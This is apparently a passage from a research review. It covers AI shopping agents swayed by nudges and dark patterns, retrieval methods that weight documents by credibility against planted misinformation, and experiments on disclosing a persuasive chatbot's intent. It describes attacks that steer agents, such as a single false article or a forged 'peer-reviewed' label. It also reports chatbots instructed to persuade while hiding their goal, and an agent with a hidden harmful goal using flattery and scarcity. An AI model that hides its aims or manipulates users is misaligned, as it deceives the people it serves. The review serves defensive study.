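Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are far more susceptible to nudges than people. Several models were, but the largest effects came from products matched on rating and price, which the human participants never saw. On the original pairs, o3 responded to nudges about as much as people did. It nearly always chose the higher-rated product, so nudges could change few of its choices. When ratings and prices were equal, the effect of nudges on o3 was six times as large.

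An agent asked to pick the better product can reasonably prefer one that is cheaper or better rated, but it is worrying that a small difference could decide the choice. Larger gaps in price or rating had little extra effect, so the agents seem to have followed something like a rule ("take the higher rating") instead of weighing how much better one product was.

The most effective nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" came second, but it is a good argument because it halves the price per item. Users' stated preferences also mattered a great deal. Expert endorsements had almost no influence on agents told that the user didn't trust experts, while agents told that the user valued experts followed them almost every time. The large effects of endorsements are therefore partly a default that agents use when they aren't told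 what the buyer cares about.

A badge from the shop can sway an agent much more than a sentence written by the seller. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a mock page of eight products and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and badges. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8% or 9%, and a scarcity tag did not raise it for any model.

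The badge offset a price rise of 65% to 138%, several times what an expert recommendation offset for GPT-4o. But the shops differed as well as the cues. With eight varied products, a 10% price rise cut the odds that an agent chose a product by only 14% to 19%. With two identical pairs of headphones, GPT-4o rejected the more expensive pair 98% of the time when it cost just 2% more. When price matters that much, only a very strong cue can offset even a small increase, so tests with identical products may understate what a cue is worth in an ordinary shop.

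### Which option comes first

The order of the options also affects agents, although not always in the same direction. In the headphone and coffee-machine experiments, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56% of trials overall and in about 65% when the cue was weak. Llama 3.1 8B chose the first product about 97% of the time. Because the product with the cue appeared first in half the trials, a model that always picks the first product would choose it half the time and appear indifferent to the cue. Buecheler and colleagues therefore excluded Llama 3.1 8B from their comparisons between models.

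The researchers also measured the effect of the first position, using identical products with no cues. It was equivalent to a price difference of 1% to 3% for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the two Claude models, and 14% for GPT-4o mini. For Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly react to price, it was equivalent to more than 80%.

In the ABxLab shop, by contrast, GPT-4o was 39.5 points less likely to choose the product it had viewed first when ratings and prices were equal. Most of the other models also favored the second product. This may be because the agent opened the pages one after the other, so it had seen the second more recently when it decided, whereas both headphone listings were in a single prompt. The bias may therefore depend on how the products are presented as much as on the model.

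Models also respond differently to the same layout. When agents chose between two neutral listings for software tools in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80% to 97% of trials, but Claude picked it in 21%. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that being listed first gave a hotel an average advantage of 2 to 4 points, but about 26 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Hotels differ in price, reviews and other features, which gives an agent more to base its choice on than two neutral listings do.

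How quickly a business sends its offer can matter more than its rank. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where businesses send offers to an agent, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. Some never waited for a second offer to compare.

People favour top listings as well. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 agent sessions with data on human shoppers and found that agents inspected more listings than people did and that rank affected their inspection less. The agents were least likely to open listings in the middle of the page. Allouah and colleagues found that telling an agent to ignore a listing's position did little to reduce its effect.

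### Deceptive designs on real websites

Some websites also use "dark patterns", page designs that lead users into actions they didn't intend, such as signing up for a subscription because its box was already ticked. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fall for them. A browser extension inserted the designs into 55 live websites, including Amazon and Starbucks, while agents or people carried out 313 ordinary tasks such as ordering a pizza. Of the 29 human participants, 25 believed that the designs came from the websites.

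Overall, people avoided 67.5% of the designs they responded to, and the five agents avoided between 62% and 68%, with no reliable difference between agents and people. Avoidance varied much more with the type of design.

| Design | People avoided | Agents avoided (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the site's preferred button more prominent | 100% | 95–100% |
| Fake signs of popularity | 91% | 93–94% |
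| Shaming the user for saying no | 85% | 83–97% |
| Seeming to require an unwanted step, such as installing an app | 92% | 83–92% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Advertisement disguised as part of the page | 60% | 45–84% |
| Confusing wording, such as double negatives | 47% | 34–52% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

Agents and people resisted open pressure but missed information they had to look for. The figure for hidden information probably overstates their failures, because the software counted one whenever someone didn't click to reveal an extra fee, and a shopper told to buy a particular item might reasonably not check.

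Agents that worked only from screenshots were better at spotting disguised advertisements than agents that also received the page's code, with boxes drawn around the buttons. A box could leave out the small word "Advertisement" above a button. However, the boxes also helped agents find the faint "close" button on a pop-up.

Best-seller claims have a strong effect on agents, but fake popularity messages have little success, probably because the tasks differ. In the published example, the popularity message promoted a free trial that the user hadn't asked for, so the agent could avoid it by following the user's instructions. An instruction to buy headphones leaves the agent to choose which pair, so a popularity claim can decide the choice.

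Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) report much worse results in *DECEPTICON*. Deceptive designs steered most of their agents in about 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people, and social proof was among the most effective designs. An AI system generated most of the test pages, and the researchers made the traps harder based on an agent's attempts at them, which may have tailored the traps to agents. But that can't fully explain the results, because agents did almost as badly on 100 saved copies of real pages.

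More reasoning did not protect the agents. When the researchers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the share of tasks in which the design worked rose from 38% to 71%. In one case, the model with the low limit dismissed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing". With the high limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the urgency as a sign that the product was worthwhile and bought it. But the share of tasks completed correctly also rose, from 16% to 27%, so with little reasoning the agent may often have got too lost to reach either the goal or the trap.

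### What each method can show

Forced choices between matched products are best for comparing cues, because only the sentence containing the cue and the price change. They are also the least like real shopping, since the agent doesn't search and the products are otherwise nearly identical. Simulated shops add realistic trade-offs and actions, and they show that a cue's effect depends on how else the products differ. In either setting, it is hard to say that the user is worse off when the agent picks a nudged product.

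Altered live sites are better at showing harm because the agent has a specific request to follow, so a subscription added to a pizza order is clearly something the user didn't ask for. But they reveal little about how strongly each design influences agents, and each agent met each type of design only about 20 to 45 times. The conflict with Cuvin and colleagues' results also shows how much the failure rate depends on the choice of tasks and agent software. Forced choices and simulated shops provide better evidence about shop badges and best-seller claims, while live sites provide better evidence about pre-ticked boxes and hidden fees.

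Most of the models are old by late 2026 standards. The price-equivalent tests include Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their fullest results are for GPT-4o, released in 2024. The newest models in ABxLab and the live-site tests are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besbes and colleagues later ran their eight-product shop on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. These models still favoured the shop's own picks and were less likely to choose sponsored products, and the effect of position still varied between them. The published results from these experiments don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or any GPT-6 model.

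## How does credibility-aware generation work?

The agents in the last two sections mostly had to decide for themselves which sources to trust. Credibility-aware generation (CAG) moves part of that decision outside the model. Each document comes with a credibility level, and the model has been trained to use it.

Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation gives the model all the retrieved documents on equal terms. A document can match the question well and still be unhelpful, outdated or false. Suppose a user asks about a recent recall of roughly 30,000 pounds of food. The search might return November 2023 reports about dinosaur-shaped chicken nuggets from Tyson Foods and 2019 reports about beef and chicken from other companies. All of them describe recalls of about the right size, so relevance alone doesn't identify the recent one.

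This example comes from Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, the paper that introduced CAG. It describes ordinary retrieval-augmented generation as:

y = LM([x, D])

Here x is the question, D is the set of retrieved documents, the square brackets mean joining them into one input, and y is the language model's answer. CAG pairs each document dᵢ with a credibility level cᵢ:

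y = LM([x, {[c₁, d₁], [c₂, d₂], …, [cₙ, dₙ]}])

In practice, the credibility level is a short phrase in front of the document. The Tyson reports begin with "High credibility of text" and the 2019 reports with "Low credibility of text". The formula changes only the input, so it doesn't by itself make the model give the Tyson reports more weight. That weighting has to come from training, or from what the model has already learned about the word "credibility".

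### The training recipe

Pan and colleagues built their training data from existing collections of questions and dialogues, in three steps:

1. The software splits the retrieved documents into pieces, some of them whole documents and some single sentences. A retrieval model scores how well each piece matches the question, and the software converts the scores into high, medium and low.
2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled pieces and the right answer. It writes an explanation of the answer that refers to both the content and the credibility of the documents.
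3. The explanation replaces the original answer. Fine-tuning then adjusts a model to produce the explanation when it receives the question and the labelled documents.

The researchers give GPT-3.5 the right answer because they didn't expect it to use the credibility labels well on its own. But GPT-3.5 is then justifying an answer it already has, so it may attribute that answer to a label that made no difference.

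The paper puts the training set at about 15,000 examples, but the breakdown in its appendix adds up to 27,440. Without one large set of medical questions, the total is 14,888, so the researchers probably didn't use that set. They trained three models, based on LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B.

Credibility-aware generation uses three levels of credibility instead of a numerical score because a coarse label tolerates small errors. In a check on untrained models, scores from 0 to 9 did worse than the three levels in 12 of 16 comparisons.

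The training labels measured only relevance, so a "low" label never meant that a document was old or that its source was unreliable. The benchmark tests whether what the model learned from these labels carries over to those cases.

### How the benchmark labels a document

The benchmark's rule combines relevance R, source reliability S and the time T between a document's publication and the question. R and S each have three levels, which we can write as 3, 2 and 1. Relevance first falls with age:

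relevance after ageing = max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1)

"Floor" means rounding down, so a document loses one level each time another full threshold period passes, but never drops below 1. To set the threshold, the researchers asked a language model three times how long news on the question would stay current, with options from one week to six months, and took the majority answer. The document's credibility is then the lower of two numbers:

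credibility = min(relevance after ageing, S)

Suppose someone asks what a malaria net costs now, and the threshold is one month.

| Page | R | Age | R after ageing | S | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's current price list | 3 | 1 week | 3 | 3 | 3 (high) |
| Charity's previous price list | 3 | 6 weeks | 2 | 3 | 2 (medium) |
| New post on an unreliable blog | 3 | 1 week | 3 | 1 | 1 (low) |
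| Old post on the same blog | 3 | 10 weeks | 1 | 1 | 1 (low) |

The old blog post is highly relevant, but two full months have passed, so its relevance falls to 3 − 2 = 1. Its source is also at the lowest level, so its label is 1. The new post gets the same label because the label is the lower of the two numbers, so freshness can't make up for an unreliable source.

A single credibility label doesn't show why a document was rated low. An irrelevant page, an outdated page and an invented one can all reach the model with the same label, although Bayes' rule treats an uninformative source differently from one that is usually wrong. The label also doesn't show whether two documents share an origin.

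### What the training added

The benchmark includes 480 four-option news-quiz questions to test how models handle misinformation. Two models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen, wrote fake articles and posts supporting wrong options. The table shows the share of correct answers when three of every four documents were fake. Guessing would give about 0.25. "Reranking" means putting the most relevant documents first.

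| Model | Plain retrieval | Reranking | Credibility labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.231 | 0.427 | 0.408 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.204 | 0.373 | 0.315 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.179 | 0.265 | 0.213 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.329 | 0.344 | 0.383 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, CAG training | – | – | 0.442 |
| Mistral 7B, CAG training | – | – | 0.613 |

CAG training nearly doubled Mistral's score with labels. Without this training, labels helped ChatGPT about as much as reranking did, but helped the smaller models less.

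Pan and colleagues' conclusion that existing models have limited sensitivity to credibility labels seems too strong given the results in their appendix. When only half the documents were fake, labels raised ChatGPT's score from 0.340 to 0.604. That was better than reranking (0.485) and both CAG-trained LLaMA models, though not the CAG-trained Mistral (0.679). Even when three-quarters of the documents were fake, ChatGPT reached 0.450 if the prompt told it to analyse each document's content and credibility.

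Ordinary fine-tuning is the most useful baseline for LLaMA. It used similar questions, but without labels and with the original short answers instead of explanations. It accounts for most of the improvement from 0.213 to 0.442 on the news quiz, and the appendix gives it a higher score than the table does, about 0.42, in what seems to be the same test. CAG training made a bigger difference on one set of questions that require facts from several documents, where it scored 0.578 and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.334. Some of that gap may come from learning to write out reasoning rather than learning to use labels.

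The scoring also favours long answers, because it accepts any reply that contains the right phrase. On one set of questions, the CAG-trained LLaMA-2 7B wrote 94 words on average, compared with about 3 for the ordinarily fine-tuned version. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tested the CAG model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Under a stricter standard that requires an exact match, it got only 5.8% right, which they attribute to its tendency to add explanations. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, it scored 21.5%, still below most of the other models tested.

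A simpler use of the labels is to delete every document marked low. ChatGPT then scored 0.291 on the news quiz, which Pan and colleagues take as evidence that deletion discards useful information. But ChatGPT should have answered most questions correctly if deletion had removed the fakes and left the real article. LLaMA-2 70B scored 0.173, worse than guessing, even though the fakes had supposedly been removed. The rule may have marked some real articles low for poor relevance, or the models may have had trouble with the answer format. Either way, the result is weak evidence against deletion.

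### Who supplies the labels?

The benchmark supplies the credibility labels, and Pan and colleagues assigned low source reliability to all the fake news they generated. The news quiz therefore tests whether a model can use credibility information, not whether it can work out which sources are credible. A model could do well by following the labels without evaluating the articles' content.

In two-route theory, that would be a strong response to a source cue. Researchers could test whether a CAG model also weighs arguments by crossing the two variables, as in the 1981 exam experiment, with high and low credibility labels given to both well-supported and badly supported articles. A model that only follows labels would accept a badly supported article as readily as a well-supported one if both were marked high.

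Better labels help. On one difficult set of questions, replacing the retrieval model's labels with perfect ones raised the CAG-trained LLaMA-2 7B's score from 0.340 to 0.626. But the perfect labels marked passages containing the evidence for the answer as high and everything else as low, so they also showed the model where to find the answer.

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested the harder skill of working out which sources are credible. They generated four miniature internets with 77 websites and 15,476 articles about invented people and events. Some sites were unreliable but not labeled as such. An agent could search and read for up to 100 rounds before answering. In half the trials, the researchers put one false article at the top of the first search results.

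That single article cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The agent could have checked it, since several independent articles supported the true claims and the false ones usually appeared nowhere else. But agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they stayed confident in their wrong answers. Rank may not be the only reason the false article had this effect, because the researchers generated it for the question's specific topic, while no single true article contained the complete answer. GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

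A system can label documents by source type, but a false label can then do more harm than no label. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's relevance by a fixed weight, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages and 0.30 for AI-generated text. At a relevance of 0.80, an AI-generated page scores 0.24 and a government page 0.72. If the AI-generated page passes as peer-reviewed, it scores 0.76 and ranks above the government page. They acknowledge that forged labels would bypass their penalty entirely. In a small test with ten questions, even with honest labels, the average share of planted false documents in the top five results fell only from 32% to 28%.

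Honest labels can also mislead, because reputable sources make mistakes and go out of date. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a search that returns two vitamin D guidelines, one from 2010 recommending 400 units and one from 2020 recommending 600 to 800. Both would get high ratings if the labels were based on reputation alone.

A source's trustworthiness can depend on the question too. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has reviewers rate a page from 0 to 1 on four things: its stake in the question (I), how strongly it argues for one side (A), how well it hides its interest (O) and how independent it appears (P). The risk score is:

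risk = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

Suppose a mattress company secretly runs a website about sleep. For a question about the best mattress, reviewers might rate the site 1, 0.75, 1 and 0.75, which gives a risk of about 0.87. The company may have no stake in a question about how long adults should sleep, in which case I and the risk are both 0. If the company fully discloses its ownership, O is 0 and so is the risk, even if the page is one-sided, because the score measures only hidden interests.

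A system can avoid labelling the whole web by searching only a vetted collection. But as *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out, such a collection can't cover every question.

CAG would also rely on labels unrelated to truth. Pan and colleagues suggest marking documents as highly credible when they match a user's interests, so that the model gives personalised recommendations. This may be convenient for choosing a holiday, but a model trained to rely on such labels could produce answers that confirm what users already believe.

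### Turning down attention instead of retraining

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, apply credibility scores without retraining the model. Their method, credibility-aware attention modification, changes the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its input. It first rescales the documents' scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

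rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The software multiplies the attention on each document's text by that document's rescaled score, leaves the question's multiplier at 1, and then scales all the weights up so that they add to 1 again. The table shows an invented example.

| Part of the input | Score | Rescaled | Attention before | After multiplying | Final attention |
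|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | – | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Document A | 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Document B | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Document C | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling always gives the lowest-scoring document zero attention, however good it is. If three documents scored 10, 10 and 9, the third would get no attention, just as if it had scored 1.

The method makes this change only in some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. To choose them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions with one false document each, turned down one head at a time, and measured how far the probability of the false answer fell. Choosing heads matters because changing all of them lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a trivia test from 64.4% to 51.5%.

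The next table shows results on that trivia test with four genuine documents and one false one. GPT-3.5 estimated the credibility scores.

| Model | No false document | False document, no defence | Labels in the prompt | Low-scoring documents deleted | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 29.7% | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 49.5% | 57.7% | 62.2% |

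CrAM recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false document. It also beat a CAG-trained model based on Llama 2 13B when the credibility scores were perfect. But the far simpler method of deleting low-scoring documents came within 5 points of CrAM on every model. CrAM also requires access to a model's internal weights, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

Labels in the prompt barely helped Qwen and hurt Llama 2, but they helped Llama 3 a good deal. Jiang and colleagues found an even larger benefit for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA. One false document cut its score from 49.9% to 19.3%, and perfect labels raised it back to 48.4% without any training. The case for CAG training therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and it looks weaker for Llama 3 than it did for Llama 2 in 2024.

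The quality of the scores was a bigger problem in that test. When a language model estimated them, CrAM fell from 50.8% to 33.4%, below both labels in the prompt (38.5%) and deletion (38.6%). Estimated scores had lowered CrAM's result much less on the trivia test, perhaps because GPT-3.5 already knew many of the answers. If so, its scores would help least on questions where the model most needs retrieval.

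### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, make this objection to relying on a model's own knowledge. They also object to CAG's use of reputation, because some sources have no reputation and a good one doesn't guarantee accuracy. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates reliability by comparing what different sources say:

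1. It puts a set of factual questions to each source separately, so that each answer rests only on that source's documents. A source with nothing relevant gives no answer.
2. It takes a vote on each question, at first with equal weights, and treats the winning answer as provisionally true.
3. It calculates w, the share of a source's answers that agree with the winners.
4. It gives the source a new weight of N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

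A source that picks at random among N possible answers is right 1/N of the time and gets a weight of zero. A source that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer, as Bayes' rule requires.

One published example uses six sources to answer when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* began. Two give November 2018, one gives November 2017 and three contain nothing relevant. A simple majority vote wrongly picks 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 26% and 32%, so with six sources their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. It had estimated the third source's reliability at 89%, which gives a weight of 4.34, so it picks 2017.

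Querying every source takes a lot of compute, so when answering a question, the system goes down its list from the most reliable source and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question by 99%, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimates on real sources, checking claims against Google News.

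| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Breaking-news account on X | 66.0% | 73.8% |

The estimates are close, but this was a fairly easy test. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news search may have returned fact-checkers' verdicts on the same claims. The researchers warn that the method would work poorly on specialised topics that few sources cover, and that a reliable account could suddenly spread falsehoods if someone hacked it.

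A deeper problem is that the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. If several websites copy the same false story, their agreement in the vote makes them all look reliable. Metales and colleagues found that copied news stories are common, so this could happen without anyone intending it.

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar weakness. It rates a document as more credible the closer its meaning is to that of the other retrieved documents. Adila, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. Copies have the same meaning, so the score would also reward repetition. One version of the method raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 43% to 50% but lowered Gemma 7B's from 26.6% to 22.6%.

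### Scoring claims instead of documents

A reliable document can contain a false sentence, and a fake one can contain true sentences. Jiang and colleagues therefore break documents into single claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Albert Einstein – was the first recipient in 1921 of – the Nobel Prize in Physics". A language model checks whether the two things exist and whether the stated relation between them holds, and gives the claim a credibility score. The system then ranks claims by:

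reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much relevance counts. The system links the best claims into chains that lead to an answer, and the answering model receives those chains instead of all the documents. With perfect scores, one version reached 53.4% with Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, compared with 48.4% for document labels. With estimated scores, its lead shrank from 5 points to 1.8 (40.3% against 38.5%). Finer scoring still needs an evaluator that can identify which claims are true.

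Other recent systems focus more on handling conflicting evidence. *ArbGraph* (2026) revises the credibility of claims as it settles disagreements between them, and withholds judgment when it has too little evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) answers directly, gives an answer that takes the conflict into account, or declines to answer, depending on how uncertain the combined evidence is. Declining is often the right response when two equally good sources disagree, but high, medium and low credibility labels don't include an instruction to do so.

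### Training a model to discount repetition

None of these labels directly addresses the repetition bias that Schuster and colleagues found, in which models switched to a less credible source's version of a fact because it appeared twice. The researchers tried to remove this bias by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to answer as it would have without the repetition.

The method uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" stays fixed, while the "student" has a small number of additional weights that training can change. The student sees each pair of conflicting tables twice, once as it is (U) and once with one table repeated (R). The teacher sees only U. Training reduces this quantity:

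loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer because of repetition.

Suppose that without repetition the teacher gives the government's version a probability of 70% and the student gives it 65%. When the social-media version appears twice, the student's figure drops to 40%. The student's divergence from the teacher's 70% is about 0.006 without repetition and 0.184 with it, so the loss is 0.2 × 0.006 + 0.8 × 0.184, or roughly 0.15. Nearly all of the loss comes from the student's reaction to the repeated table, so training mainly corrects that reaction.

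The researchers trained the student on 1,500 pairs of tables attributed to newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on two types of source it had not seen in training, governments and social-media users. They also added an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. The results below are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
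|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The first row is the source of the paper's main claim that the method cuts repetition bias by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. In the second row, the preference for government more than doubled, so the method didn't just preserve the original preference. The added instruction may explain part of that increase and part of the fall in repetition bias.

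Schuster and colleagues note that deleting duplicate tables would also have worked in their experiment. Real copies are harder to remove because newspapers reword and shorten them, and the researchers don't know whether the training would carry over to these altered copies. The method also takes the teacher's original preferences as its target, whether or not they were sensible.

Another risk is that the model learns to ignore independent confirmation. Training reduced the difference between its responses to two users with a table each and its responses to two users named above a single table. That is an improvement if the second user copied the first, but not if both checked the fact independently. The training examples contained repeated tables but no independent confirmations, so the model could not learn the difference from them.

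## Does knowing persuasion tactics help people and models resist them?

The labels in credibility-aware generation describe how far to trust a document. Persuasion knowledge concerns what the persuader is trying to do, and how. A visitor to the charity's donation page, for instance, could know any of three things about its chatbot:

- that it is an AI
- that it has instructions to get a donation from her
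- that its midnight deadline is a scarcity tactic

Notices often contain more than one of these facts, so it is hard to tell which of them protects people. EU law now requires chatbot providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. In the best experiment so far, telling people only this made almost no difference to how much the chatbot persuaded them, but also telling them its intent and instructions halved its persuasive effect.

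### What the chatbot is and what it wants

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment run with 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a 0–100 scale, chatted about it with GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six turns, and rated it again. The chatbot's fact-heavy instructions, which had worked best in the Levers study, also told it to hide its goal. The researchers chose policies on which that study had found fairly strong effects.

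One group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner with the same information throughout the chat. The third group saw the badge and a longer card, which stated that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and not to reveal this goal. The card also gave the position the chatbot would defend, stated that it would use facts and expert opinion, and quoted its instructions.

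| Disclosure | Average shift toward the policy | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% |

The AI label had no detectable effect, but an ordinary significance test can miss a real effect if the sample is too small. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They set the limit in advance at 3.7 points in either direction. They then ran two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the label lowered persuasion by at least 3.7 points, and one against the possibility that it raised persuasion by that much. Passing both is the same as finding that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the limits:

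−3.7 < −1.97 and 2.08 < 3.7

The estimate at the centre of this interval is 0.06 points, which differs from the 0.5-point gap in the table because the analysis adjusts for people's starting attitudes. The label could still have had an effect of a point or two, but not one close to the 6.8-point reduction from adding the intent disclosure.

The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. In the group with no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 30% falsely remembered seeing a label.

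The intent disclosure made people more aware that the chatbot had tried to influence them, raising their persuasion knowledge scores by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the label alone. Counter-arguing, such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's messages, rose by 0.49 points. Anger hardly changed. People who saw the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't stopped taking part.

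This looks more like elaboration than automatic dismissal of anything resembling a sales pitch. But participants answered the questions about counter-arguing after they gave their final attitudes, so the order doesn't show that counter-arguing caused the resistance. The researchers also didn't vary the strength of the arguments, so people may have resisted strong ones as much as weak ones.

The experiment also can't show which part of the longer card worked, because everyone in that group saw all of it. Learning that the chatbot was hiding its purpose may have put people off more than the purpose itself did. A follow-up experiment could test this by randomly including or omitting each part of the card.

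### A general warning does about as well

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, come closer to isolating the effect of knowing about persuasion tactics. They warned some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning was about language models in general, and they didn't tell participants that the model in the study had been prompted to persuade.

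Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced attitude change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, one group also learned which position the chatbot would argue for. Their attitudes moved 3.5 points less than those of people who got no warning. For people who got only the general warning, the reduction was 3.2 points. Both estimates are imprecise, and the researchers ran no equivalence test on the difference, so the extra information may still have had a modest effect.

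The 48% figure may understate how much of the persuasive effect the warning removed. The chatbot usually argued against the participant's initial position, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the change in the unwarned group was therefore probably not due to persuasion.

In both papers, people who knew a chatbot might be trying to change their minds may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. Orchinik and Rand partly addressed this in their first experiment by including a choice about where to donate $100, but this was only one of the five items they averaged.

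The warning didn't significantly lower trust in generative AI overall (an estimated drop of 0.8 points out of 100). That is reassuring, but general trust in AI is a poor measure of whether people can still learn from a chatbot that is right. Neither team tested a warning on a chatbot arguing for a well-established claim, such as that a vaccine is safe.

Warnings may have less effect when people are shopping. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book by only about 6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Halving the chatbot's influence would have meant a drop of about 20 points, which is well outside the range consistent with the data. One possible reason is that people choosing between two unfamiliar novels lose little by accepting the sponsored one, whereas people who suspect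 a political chatbot have an existing opinion to defend.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data two days before the requirement began to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) give practical advice on the duty, with examples that include chatbots, voice assistants and bots on social networks, according to the law firm William Fry. The duty doesn't apply when a reasonably informed person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, but under the guidelines this exception is narrow.

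According to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026), the transparency duties are partly meant to reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. Almost everyone in the experiment recognised the chatbot as an AI, so the result suggests that a label does little to reduce persuasion when people already know they are talking to an AI. A label could still help on a social network, where someone arguing with a bot may believe it is a person.

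Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose the EU's rules on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, as a better model. The rules require political advertisements to be identifiable as political and to name their sponsors. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain their main targeting criteria and the logic behind them. The regulation doesn't cover AI chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign to disclose its chatbot's goal and instructions.

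Campaigns would have little reason to disclose their intent voluntarily, because participants who saw the disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. A campaign could also publish misleading instructions, so the researchers argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. Even an honest disclosure covers only written instructions, so it would miss any influence that comes from training, such as a chatbot's learned tendency to agree with its users.

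### Naming the tactic during the conversation

The disclosures described so far came before the conversation, but Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, pointed out tactics as an AI used them. They asked 488 Americans to seek advice from an agent with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money toward high-risk decisions. The agent could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

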